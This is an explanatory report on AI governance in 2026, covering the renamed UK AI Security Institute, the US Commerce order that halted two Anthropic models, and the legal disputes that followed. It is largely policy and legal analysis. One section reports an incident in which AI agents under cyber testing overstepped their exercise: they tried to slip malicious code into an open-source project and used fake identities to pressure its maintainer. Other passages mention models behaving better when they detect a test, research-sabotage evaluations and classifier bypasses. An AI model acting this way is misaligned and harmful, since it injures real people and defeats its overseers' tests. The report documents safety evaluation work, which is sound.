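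The arrangement's informality also weakens Chief Justice Roberts's argument about knowing whom to blame. If a CAISI test showed that a model was dangerous and no one acted, the White House and the Commerce Department, which still formally runs CAISI, could each blame the other.

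## How has the UK AI Safety Institute changed since 2025?

Britain dropped the word "safety" from its institute's name in February 2025, almost four months before the United States did. Since then, UK AISI has been through less upheaval than its American counterpart. It has done more research on AI systems that act against their users' wishes, and it still publishes its findings on American models. But it has no more legal power than when it started, and ministers can change its priorities simply by announcing new ones.

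### The February 2025 announcement

Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, announced the new name at the Munich Security Conference. The government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* (2025), focused the institute on serious risks "with security implications", such as chemical and biological weapons, hacking, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute would set up a criminal misuse team with the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, and work with the defence ministry's science laboratory. It would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech".

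The government tied these changes to economic growth, arguing that a stronger institute would raise public confidence in AI and so speed up its use across the economy. On the same day, it announced an agreement with Anthropic to explore AI in public services and scientific research, and said it wanted similar deals with other leading companies. In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, Kyle rejected "the doomsayers and the pessimists" but also said that growth depended on dealing with AI's risks.

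Kyle was responsible for both the institute and the separate unit that negotiated the Anthropic deal, so he was seeking a partnership with Anthropic while his officials tested its models. No published evidence suggests that anyone softened a test result for this reason, but a formally independent body would not have had this conflict of interest.

Kyle promised that the institute's work would not change. Ten days later he told Parliament that the new name better reflected the priorities its staff had "always focused on", according to Parallel Parliament (2025), a site that republishes parliamentary records. That was only partly true, because the institute's founding document, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, covered both safety and security and listed biased outputs among the things the institute might test for.

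The defence partnership also drew criticism from the AI Now Institute, an American research group. Its *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* (2025) warned that using frontier AI in military and intelligence work could itself threaten national security, because the systems are vulnerable to hacking.

### What the institute worked on afterwards

The clearest loss is the institute's work on bias. The problem remained, and in September 2026 a committee of MPs and peers reported that AI's risks to human rights were particularly acute for Black and minority ethnic people (Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026)). Existing regulators can still act against discrimination, but few have the institute's technical skill or its access to models before release.

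Ministers were less strict about the other excluded topic. UK AISI went on to run experiments on how well chatbots change people's political views, which is about as close to political speech as AI safety research gets. The study, published in *Science*, had almost 77,000 participants and found that the methods that made a model more persuasive also tended to make it less accurate. AISI was still featuring it on its home page in October 2026.

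The institute's work on alignment grew. In July 2025 it launched the Alignment Project, an international fund for research on making AI systems do what people intend. By mid-2026 the institute reported more than £15 million in research grants of all kinds. In November 2025 its *Investigating models for misalignment* reported misalignment tests of three Claude models, including a version of Opus 4.5 that Anthropic had not yet released. Such tests are harder than tests of ability, because testers must find out what a model would do given a chance to misbehave, and a model that detects a test may behave better than usual.

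Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) described the methods in more detail in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*. They looked for signs that four models would sabotage research and found no confirmed case. This is reassuring about those models, but the tests are new and could have missed something.

The institute also continued its work on misuse. In February 2026 it published an automated method for bypassing the strongest safeguards on AI models, according to AISI's list of posts. It has also measured how far models with downloadable weights lag behind the best closed models in hacking. The gap was six to ten months for most of 2025 and four to seven months for more recent models. An order to halt a leading firm's model would do little lasting good if anyone could download an equivalent half a year later.

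The staff and budget figures are less complete, but they don't suggest a cut. The institute had just over 30 technical staff in May 2024 and more than 100 by 2025, though much of that growth came before the renaming. The Associated Press's comparison with the American body's $10 million budget implies a British budget of about $80 million a year. The November 2026 Budget added £500 million for AI-powered cyber defences, frontier AI testing and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). The government did not say how much of this would go to the institute.

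Kyle's promise has therefore held up fairly well, except on bias. Research on loss of control grew, though an outsider judging by the name alone would have expected it to shrink.

The international network of safety institutes also dropped "safety" from its name. It began in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, with the United States as its first chair. It is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain chairs it, according to a ministerial answer in UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The United States, the European Union and France are still members. The new name describes laboratory work that a government can support whatever its view of regulation, which may have helped keep the United States in the network.

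### The test that went wrong in July 2026

The institute tests models' hacking ability with some of their safety filters off and with access to the open internet. On 28 July 2026 its security team noticed unusual data leaving its research systems, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). Some of the AI agents under test had gone beyond the exercise and acted against real people and organisations. They had tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and had created fake identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it (Dunton, 2026, *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*).

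The institute disclosed the incident a week after discovering it and named the developers, Anthropic and OpenAI. According to MLex's *OpenAI, Anthropic incident prompts UK evaluation overhaul as AI risk shifts* (2026), it also changed its testing procedures and warned that an agent could cause harm without anyone trying to misuse it.

In October the institute published a longer account of the attack on the software project by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*. It found that the attack had caused no harm. Its researchers then replayed the scenario under different conditions. The model attacked no less often when told that its target was a real, unrelated person, although it often said, when asked separately, that such an attack would be harmful. Newer Claude models attacked less often but said more often that they were being tested, so some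 of the improvement may not carry over to real use. In its own assessment that month, Anthropic called Mythos 5's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

The institute had a lot to lose from publishing this. It had let a dangerous system reach the public internet, and its staff found out from the data traffic after the agents had acted. The disclosure also embarrassed a company that the government wanted as a partner. The story might have come out anyway, because people outside government had been targets, but that doesn't explain the detailed follow-up the institute published two months later. In the same months, the American body published no test results focused on an American company's model.

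### A team inside the Cabinet Office

UK AISI can publish this freely because ministers let it. It is a directorate, a team of civil servants within a government department, and no statute sets out its duties or protects its leaders or budget. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026) notes that developers deal with it voluntarily. A company that disliked its findings could stop sharing models before release, and the institute could complain but not force it to resume.

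In July 2026 the new government of Prime Minister Andy Burnham abolished the institute's parent, the technology department. It split the department's work among other ministries and moved the institute to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister and the cabinet. The government's fact sheet, *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), also announced an AI Taskforce in the prime minister's office to "unlock the opportunities" of AI for growth and public services. The Institute for Government, a think tank, warned that moving responsibilities around would create uncertainty and a loss of focus, just as the technology department had recovered from the disruption of being set up.

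In September Jade Leung, previously the institute's chief technology officer, became both its vice-chair and the taskforce's security adviser (Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026)), so a warning from Leung can now reach the prime minister quickly. But Leung also advises a team whose main job is to increase the benefits of AI, and an adviser who depends on being listened to may hesitate to recommend a measure with large downsides.

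The arrangement worked well on 29 November, when the institute wrote to Burnham that AI companies were using AI to build their next models and that this appeared to be speeding up development. Burnham told MPs that the institute believed, though with great uncertainty, that "capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them" (transcript in Byrne, *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*, 2026). The institute added that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems (The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026).

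Burnham had the letter published within a day. The institute published its *Technical primer* on the same subject that afternoon. A prime minister who wanted to spare an AI firm could have kept the letter private, and no law would have required the institute's staff to tell anyone else.

### Growth and the competition authority

The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) is a better guide than UK AISI to how British ministers treat an official who obstructs a company, because UK AISI is not a regulator. In December 2024 Prime Minister Keir Starmer and two senior ministers wrote to the main British regulators asking for ideas to raise growth. On 21 January 2025 the CMA's chair, Marcus Bokkerink, stepped down under pressure from the government with more than two years of his five-year term left. His interim replacement was Doug Gurr, who once ran Amazon's British business.

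The finance minister, Rachel Reeves, said Bokkerink had recognised it was time to make way for someone who shared the government's strategic direction. Ministers wanted faster and more predictable decisions, and many business leaders thought the CMA discouraged investment. Their best-known example was its 2023 decision to block Microsoft's purchase of the games company Activision Blizzard, which it later allowed in an altered form. An elected government is entitled to care about such complaints, and Parliament had already required many regulators to consider economic growth.

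The critics objected mainly to the timing and the choice of successor. The CMA had gained new powers over the largest technology companies three weeks earlier and was already examining Amazon's position in cloud computing. Other regulators could also see what might happen to a chair whom ministers considered bad for growth.

British law lets ministers remove a CMA chair only on limited grounds, such as misbehaviour, and nobody accused Bokkerink of any. The protection made no difference because he agreed to resign, as the chair of the American communications regulator did at President Eisenhower's request in 1960. A British AI regulator with the same protection could lose its chair in the same way before it issued a halt order.

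It is harder to show that the change altered the CMA's decisions. In March 2025 the CMA concluded that Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI did not qualify for a merger investigation. The campaign group Foxglove pointed out that the CMA had spent more than a year on the question, then decided it within weeks of Gurr's arrival. But in July the CMA's cloud inquiry recommended that the authority consider using its new powers against Amazon and Microsoft, and in October the CMA brought Google and Apple under those powers. Its decisions under the new chair did not consistently favour big technology companies.

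Ministers' closeness to AI companies has also caused concern. In September 2026 Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, wrote to the AI minister about Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister. Clifford had taken a global lobbying job with Anthropic while still chairing ARIA, a public body that funds research, much of it on AI. Onwurah called this "a clear conflict of interest" in the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026).

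### The promised law

In a statement on the UK Parliament site early in 2025, shortly before the institute was renamed, ministers were still promising it a stronger role and "binding requirements on the handful of companies" with the most powerful models. But in October, when a member of the House of Lords asked whether the institute would get binding powers, the minister answered that existing regulators should deal with most AI systems at the point of use (Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025)).

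On 14 September 2026 the Joint Committee on Human Rights reported that British regulators cannot test AI systems before release or block those that pose unacceptable risks. It called for an AI bill and a single independent statutory regulator with power to punish wrongdoing. Under its proposals, some uses of AI would be illegal, and other high-risk systems would need approval in advance.

Prior approval would give Britain a power very close to a halt order, since a regulator could stop a release by withholding permission. But the committee was mainly concerned with discrimination, privacy and people's ability to challenge automated decisions, so Parliament would have to decide whether to require approval also for models that might help build a weapon or escape their developer's control.

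The government had two months to reply, according to Rijo's *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* (2026). It missed the deadline, as Privacy International complained in *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights*. Its reply on 20 November stressed the role of existing regulators.

Ministers seem to have been undecided for most of the autumn. Narayan (2026), the AI minister, wrote to another committee in September that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". As of that month, Britain had not signed a Finnish-led declaration calling for human control of AI and mandatory measures before release, according to Wingate (2026) in *Burnham urged to back international call for tougher AI rules*. Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, reported in October that the government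 was struggling to agree on how far rules should go and which risks to address.

### Burnham's Manchester Compact

On 30 November, with the institute's letter in hand, Burnham told a committee of senior MPs that the world was nearing a point where AI could improve itself without human direction. He proposed a "Manchester Compact", an agreement that Britain would seek as president of the G20 group of large economies in 2027. It would have four principles:

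- people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in
- developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly
- independent experts can check how developers manage those risks
- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of bad actors

Burnham suggested that the independent experts might work inside the AI companies, where they would see much more than the institute does when it tests a finished model. He also announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair. This would make it clear who was responsible for a decision about a dangerous model, but the committee's job is to exploit AI's opportunities as well as manage its risks, so the same ministers would have to weigh a halt against lost growth.

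The proposal is vague about stopping a model. Its first principle comes closest to addressing this, but Burnham did not say whether a government or only the developer would have the right to step in. He indicated that common international principles should come before an AI bill, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). The government has given no timetable for a bill. The target date for the compact is the G20 summit of November 2027, though Burnham accepted that governments might need to start on safeguards sooner.

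Britain has decent reasons for going to other countries first. Most of the leading developers are American, so a British order could do little more than cut off British users. A company facing similar rules everywhere would also find it harder to threaten to take its investment elsewhere.

The drawback is that other governments can then delay British law. The United States is a G20 member, and Trump told the United Nations in September that he would resist attempts to rein in the technology, hours before Burnham gave his first speech on the subject at the same meeting (Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*). Trump has since spoken of "guardrails", a word Burnham deliberately borrowed in November. But even if every G20 member signed the compact in 2027, Parliament would still have to pass a law before a British regulator could use the compact to stop a company.

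## What happened when the US government made Anthropic withdraw two models?

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop foreigners from using its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't tell which of its users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone that night. Commerce withdrew the order 18 days later. The episode showed that the government could take a leading AI firm's product away within hours. But the government never published its evidence, and officials gave several different reasons for acting.

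### One model in two versions

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes them as the same underlying model with different safeguards. Mythos 5 is exceptionally good at finding flaws in software and turning them into attacks, so Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive work. Fable 5 was for the public, and smaller AI systems called classifiers scanned its conversations and blocked requests that looked like hacking. Anthropic set the classifiers to block many harmless requests too, so that anyone who got past them would probably get only harmless answers.

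The government knew about the release in advance. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) lists US officials and UK AISI among those who spent thousands of hours trying to break Fable's safeguards before launch. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), a source close to the company said the government had not objected to the release. Another told Reuters that the government had approved it. No law required approval, but a firm that had shown officials its model could reasonably expect them not to ban it three days after launch.

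Anthropic's relations with the government were already bad, partly because of a dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of the company's models. The White House had also threatened Anthropic with export controls a couple of weeks earlier. According to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), the White House said it had learned that Anthropic had given access to Mythos to a foreign organisation with direct ties to the Chinese Communist Party.

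### From Amazon's warning to the order

Amazon's researchers found a way to make Fable do some security work that its classifiers should have blocked. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the problem with the White House. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and sells it computing power, so it had little obvious reason to exaggerate. Cai and Haslett (2026) reported for Politico, in *The whirlwind 24 hours that led to export controls on Anthropic*, that Amazon was answering a request for feedback, according to a person familiar with the discussions.

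White House officials sent Jassy to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent about the flaw in Fable but stressed that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every leading lab's models, according to Fortune's *Inside Trump’s Anthropic crackdown*. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning.

On Friday morning Bessent met the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, and others to decide what to do. Officials then held three calls with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. They wanted Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily and work with the government on a fix. Amodei defended the safeguards and asked for more time and information, but did not agree to withdraw anything. Bessent told him this was a "bad decision", according to the syndicated text of Politico's account.

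The two sides disagree about how much choice Anthropic had. A senior White House official said that export controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us". A person close to Anthropic said there was no begging, only a 90-minute deadline with no details of the threat. An Anthropic source told Axios that the deadline came in a call at 1 pm. It would therefore have expired at 2:30 pm, almost three hours before Commerce's letter arrived at 5:21 pm. Both accounts may be partly true if officials issued an ultimatum and kept arguing after it expired.

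By about 10 pm users had lost access to Fable. Barely a day had passed since Amazon's warning.

Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, joined some of the calls, but according to the published accounts, the White House and the Treasury drove the decision. Kessler told Congress in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks, S&P Global (2026) reported. He also confirmed that other departments had not formally reviewed the order, and said that an is-informed letter, unlike a decision on a licence application, does not need their approval.

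### What the letter said

Journalists soon obtained copies of the letter. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that it needed a licence before giving the models to any destination worldwide or to any "foreign person", according to Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The requirement would last "until further notice", and Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties for breaking it. It applied to Anthropic's foreign employees, except permanent residents of the United States, who do not count as foreign under the export rules. The employees affected may have included some of the people best able to fix the flaw.

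Lutnick wrote that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might get hold of the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). But he did not explain how they would do this or mention any particular flaw. Anthropic was already trying to keep out users in hostile countries.

The order did not bar Americans from using the models. If Anthropic had been able to check users' nationality, an American criminal could have kept using Fable while a British hospital's security team lost access. Export controls are an unreliable way to stop a model that is dangerous in anyone's hands, because a firm that can check nationality can keep selling the model to Americans.

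### How serious was the flaw?

David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, said the flaw allowed the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had put its product ahead of safety. Another senior official accused the company of "recklessness", according to *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026).

Anthropic replied that the method was narrow. In its view, the dangerous kind of bypass is universal, unlocking a wide range of hacking abilities at once, and nobody had found one for Fable. The method Amazon reported had found a few minor software flaws. Anthropic later gave the same tasks to weaker models, and several, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. In one case Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. Every model Anthropic tested could do that too, including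 its small Claude Haiku 4.5.

Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request. She told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line with what's actually in the research report", because defenders need AI to do this kind of work. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting Anthropic, though it is unclear how many had seen the report.

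Anthropic's comparison is good evidence that the results in Amazon's report were unremarkable, but weaker evidence about what a skilled attacker could have done with the same method and more time. Anthropic said the method exposed none of the abilities that set Mythos apart, but it had an obvious interest in reaching that conclusion.

The best evidence for the government's side may be a review by the National Security Agency. A White House official said that the administration had asked the agency to review Amazon's findings and felt it had "proof". The agency's expertise in hacking gives its opinion weight, but it had less than a day to form one, and the government has not said what the review proved. Anthropic accepted that the bypass worked but disagreed with the government about whether it gave attackers anything they couldn't easily get elsewhere. The agency has published no finding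 on that point.

CAISI's role is less clear. When a member of Congress asked whether the export bureau had done its own analysis, Kessler said that assessing models was CAISI's job. But Transformer reported that CAISI played only a peripheral part in the decision. According to Anthropic, CAISI later tested both the original and the improved safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If that is accurate, the government's testers thought highly of the safeguards whose failure had prompted the order. But Anthropic is the only public source for their opinion, because the White House had told CAISI earlier that month to stop publishing its assessments.

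On the public evidence, Anthropic was probably right about this particular flaw. The government's better argument was that officials could not know on the first day whether the bypass was as narrow as Anthropic believed, and Fable was a new public version of a model that could find and exploit software flaws better than nearly any human. A pause of a few days to find out would have been easy to defend. Eighteen days is harder to defend on this ground, because Anthropic's technical staff were meeting officials in person by 15 June.

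### Is using a model remotely an export?

Lutnick's letter cited two provisions. One is 50 U.S.C. 4817, a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used that power. The other is 15 C.F.R. 744.22, a regulation that lets Commerce require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk of an item reaching military-intelligence users in certain countries.

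The main legal problem is that Fable's users never received the model. They sent prompts and got answers back, while the weights stayed on the servers that ran the model. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the export bureau had advised that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Companies have relied widely on these opinions, which were still on the bureau's website in June, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

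In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let Commerce control remote use of restricted technology. The bill was still pending when Commerce lifted the order. Mayer Brown, a law firm, treats the bill as a sign that Commerce did not yet have this authority. That inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because Congress sometimes passes a law just to remove doubt about a power an agency may already have.

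Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, was more sympathetic to the government. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, called the legal framework "facially plausible" but the facts murky. The argument separates three things that Commerce might be trying to control:

- The model's weights are the easiest to control under existing law. But a control on weights would mainly affect foreign staff at AI firms, since ordinary users never touch them.
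- The model's answers might count as controlled "technology" if they contain information necessary to develop or use other controlled items, such as software for cyberattacks.
- Access to the running model is the most doubtful case. Commerce would have to argue that Anthropic's safeguards were too weak to stop dangerous answers, so it had to block all foreign access as a precaution.

On this view, the legality of the order depends partly on the disputed facts about the flaw. If the safeguards worked well, blocking everything would be hard to justify.

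Rozenshtein wrote before the letter became public. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, a Harvard Law Review blog essay published afterwards, was more sceptical. The rule on foreigners inside the United States covers only a "release" of technology, which means revealing the technology itself. The export bureau said in 2016 that potential access does not count as a release. A Fable user sees neither the model's weights nor its source code, so the essay called it "a considerable stretch" to treat an answer as a release.

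Commerce's best reply may be that a foreign lab could copy some of Fable's abilities through distillation, without seeing its weights. In distillation, someone sends a model a huge number of questions and trains another model on the answers. The essay answers by comparing this to ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which a computer converts into object code that it can run. A determined engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from the object code, yet the rule on releases to foreigners inside the United States excludes object code. By the same reasoning, the possibility of distillation probably should not turn a chatbot into a controlled release.

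The essay also doubts that this order can be defended by treating the models' answers as technology. Lutnick restricted the models themselves and did not say which controlled items their answers would help someone develop. The military-intelligence rule is also a poor fit, because it applies to listed countries, including China and Russia, whereas the order covered foreigners from every country. Mayer Brown thought the models' hacking abilities gave the concern about foreign intelligence services some factual basis, but knew of no precedent for a worldwide restriction on that ground.

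Rozenshtein and the Harvard essay reach different conclusions, but both accept that Commerce can probably control weights, and both doubt that remote use alone is an export. The wording of the letter favours the sceptical view. But a weak legal argument can be enough for a short halt, because the order takes effect at once and a firm can challenge it only on narrow grounds.

### The lawsuit and the letter from Congress

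Anthropic called the order disproportionate but obeyed it and negotiated, probably for two reasons. A lawsuit might have taken months while its newest models stayed offline. The company was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and Fortune (2026) noted that open hostility with the administration could have obstructed that sale.

A customer, Legion LegalTech, sued instead. The legal software company had employees in Canada and had built its platform on Fable. On 23 June it asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order, according to The Next Web (2026). MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) says the company claimed a contractual right to use Fable and argued that the order exceeded the government's powers under the export control act. The company also argued that the model's answers were "informational materials", the category that helped to defeat the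 first Trump administration's restrictions on TikTok.

Commerce lifted the order a week later, and no court ruling had been reported by early December. The government could argue that the case is moot because the restriction is gone, and Legion could reply that Commerce kept the right to reimpose it. Without a ruling, the next firm to get such a letter will not know whether it is lawful, and will have the same reasons as Anthropic to obey it anyway.

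Congress did not get a decision in time either. On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent Lutnick twelve questions (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They asked what technical tests supported the order, whether other public models had the same abilities, and who would decide when to restore access. They also asked whether Commerce had consulted other agencies and the public, as they read the 2018 act to require for emerging technologies. The members could demand explanations, but they had no quick way to confirm, change or end the order.

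### How the order ended

Commerce first relaxed the order on 26 June. Lutnick wrote that talks with Anthropic had "yielded significant progress", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Organisations on an approved list could use Mythos 5 again, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's own, according to the letter's text in Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. Fable remained blocked, so the version with fewer safeguards came back first. This makes sense if Commerce was mainly worried about who would use the model.

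On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, citing the export bureau's evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by them, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Fable's users began to regain access the next day.

By then, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's method in more than 99% of cases but also interrupted harmless programming work more often. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, as well as computing power for official testing. Lutnick's letter recorded broader commitments to look for and deal with security risks, work with the government on standards for releasing models, and report malicious activity.

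The letter left Anthropic exposed to another halt. Commerce could reimpose the licence requirement "should circumstances change" or if Anthropic broke its commitments, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) by the law firm Spencer Fane. The firm points out that the letter set no criteria for doing so and promised no notice, hearing or appeal. Lutnick addressed the letter to Tom Brown, Anthropic's chief compute officer, rather than Amodei, which the firm thought reinforced the impression that the two sides had negotiated around a personal conflict.

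### Was the order warranted, durable and confined to its grounds?

The order shows that a US administration is willing to halt a valuable company's main product, so a firm can no longer assume that its economic importance will protect it. Investors had valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May, and the White House still described innovation as its "number one goal".

It is less clear that the government would act whenever the danger warranted it. Officials and government testers examined Fable before launch and did not stop it, and the government acted only after other companies complained. If Amazon had kept its findings to itself, the government would probably not have issued an order. The administration was also already quarrelling with Anthropic, so this case is weak evidence of how it would treat a company it liked.

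The order stayed in force for 18 days despite pressure from customers, security experts and members of Congress. It ended after Anthropic fixed the reported flaw, as a halt should, but outsiders can't tell whether the fix was the real reason. Mitchell reported that an official had instead said on the day of the order that the models had to stay locked down until the government's own security systems were stronger, which might take a few weeks. The government has not said whether it met that condition before Lutnick lifted the controls. Lutnick did not need a judge or Congress to agree, and no one could check his decision against a published standard because there wasn't one.

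The order does worst at keeping to its stated grounds. Lutnick's letter gave one reason, but officials and anonymous sources gave others, and each reason implies a different remedy. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) reported one of the other reasons, a suspicion that a China-linked group had already used Mythos.

| Reason given | Who gave it | What would remove the reason |
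|---|---|---|
| Foreign military intelligence might get the models | Lutnick's letter | Better checks on users from the countries of concern |
| Someone could bypass Fable's safeguards | Sacks and anonymous officials | A fix for the bypass |
| A China-linked group may have used Mythos | An anonymous source | Closing that group's access |
| The government's own systems were not ready | An anonymous official | Stronger government security |
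| Anthropic did not take the problem seriously | Anonymous sources | A change in the company's attitude |

Several of these worries could have been sincere, but together they give other firms little guidance. Sacks denied any link to the Pentagon dispute, and no published document shows one. One person familiar with the government's thinking said the order "would have never happened" if Anthropic had taken the flaw seriously and moved to fix it or pause access. By that account, Anthropic's response mattered at least as much as the flaw.

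Lutnick later gave a similar explanation of why the administration trusted Anthropic again. "They've done what we asked," he said in September, according to Axios' *Lutnick* (2026). "They're back on the right side." He may have meant the security commitments, but a company could easily interpret his words as a demand for political obedience.

Kessler was more explicit about using export controls for a purpose well beyond keeping the two models away from foreign military intelligence. He told Congress that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the June executive order's review process, which is officially voluntary.

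In the earlier invented example, a 0.18 chance of a $2 billion halt gave a firm a $360 million incentive to comply, assuming compliant firms faced no risk of a halt. Suppose the June order convinces the firm that it has a 0.50 chance of being halted if it breaks the rules and a 0.32 chance if it follows them. Its incentive to comply is then $2 billion × (0.50 − 0.32), which is still $360 million. The firm is much more afraid of the government and has more reason to spend money on good relations with the White House, but it has no more reason to spend money on safety.

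## Did the US government treat rival AI firms alike?

In 2026 the US government twice used binding powers against Anthropic. The Pentagon excluded the company from military systems in March, and Commerce issued its export order in June. Two weeks after that order, officials asked OpenAI to hold back a new model rather than ordering it to. The administration may have been hostile to Anthropic, but Anthropic had also refused two demands from officials, while OpenAI agreed to the request. By August officials were treating the two companies much more alike.

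### Why the Pentagon called Anthropic a supply-chain risk

American law lets the government exclude a supplier from sensitive contracts as a "supply-chain risk", for example because an enemy might sabotage its products. The supplier can still develop its products and sell them elsewhere, so this is not a halt order. Lawfare describes two statutes that grant this power, and the Pentagon used both against Anthropic. Lawfare found only one earlier use on the public record.

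Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California recounts the dispute in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. The Pentagon gave the company a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. Throughout, Anthropic's terms barred the military from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack with little or no human control.

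In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, one on weapons and one on surveillance. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough to control weapons, and that existing law did not anticipate what AI could do in surveillance.

On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 pm on the 27th to accept. He threatened otherwise to designate it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused in a public statement on the 26th. The next afternoon, Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" online and told every federal agency to stop using its technology. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and said no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, even work unrelated to defence.

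On 2 March Emil Michael, the Pentagon official negotiating with Anthropic, signed the memo that justified the designation. The memo called the company an unacceptable threat to national security. On the morning of 4 March, the day Anthropic received the formal letter, Michael emailed Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

### The government's argument

The Pentagon had a serious reason to object to Anthropic's terms. A commander who plans an operation around an AI system needs to know it will work, and Michael said Anthropic had wanted the military to call the company in real time for exceptions. Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche argued that operational control belongs to the president and the Pentagon (quoted in Fox News, *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*). Similarly, Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s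 Ruling* for the America First Policy Institute, a research group, accepted that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but thought a supplier creates uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful military uses.

The demand also applied to every AI supplier. In January Hegseth had ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into all the Pentagon's contracts for AI services, and he told Anthropic that other suppliers had never raised the same concerns.

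These arguments explain why the Pentagon might stop buying Claude, but not why a contractor should be unable to use Claude for its payroll or why the housing finance regulator had to drop it. Amodei had offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

### Two courts on motive and national security

Anthropic challenged the two designations in separate courts. Lin issued a temporary injunction in March and ruled for the company on most of its claims on 27 August. To prove retaliation, Anthropic had to show that its public statements were a substantial reason for the government's actions. The government could still win by proving that it would have done the same without those statements.

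The government argued that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years without being punished, and that the Pentagon acted only when the company refused its terms. The timing alone can't show whether the refusal was the reason, because the ultimatum, the refusal and Amodei's statement all came within three days. Lin relied more on what officials wrote, including Michael's statement in a memo that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin also read a government filing as conceding that accepting the terms on 27 February would not have saved the company.

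Lin agreed that courts owe the government deference on national security, but found that the government's actions contradicted its stated fear. Hegseth had threatened to treat Anthropic as essential to national security days before calling it a danger. By April, according to news reports that Lin cites, the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, was deploying Anthropic's Mythos model. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. Lin concluded that officials had wanted to make a public example of a critic and had violated the company's rights to free speech and due process.

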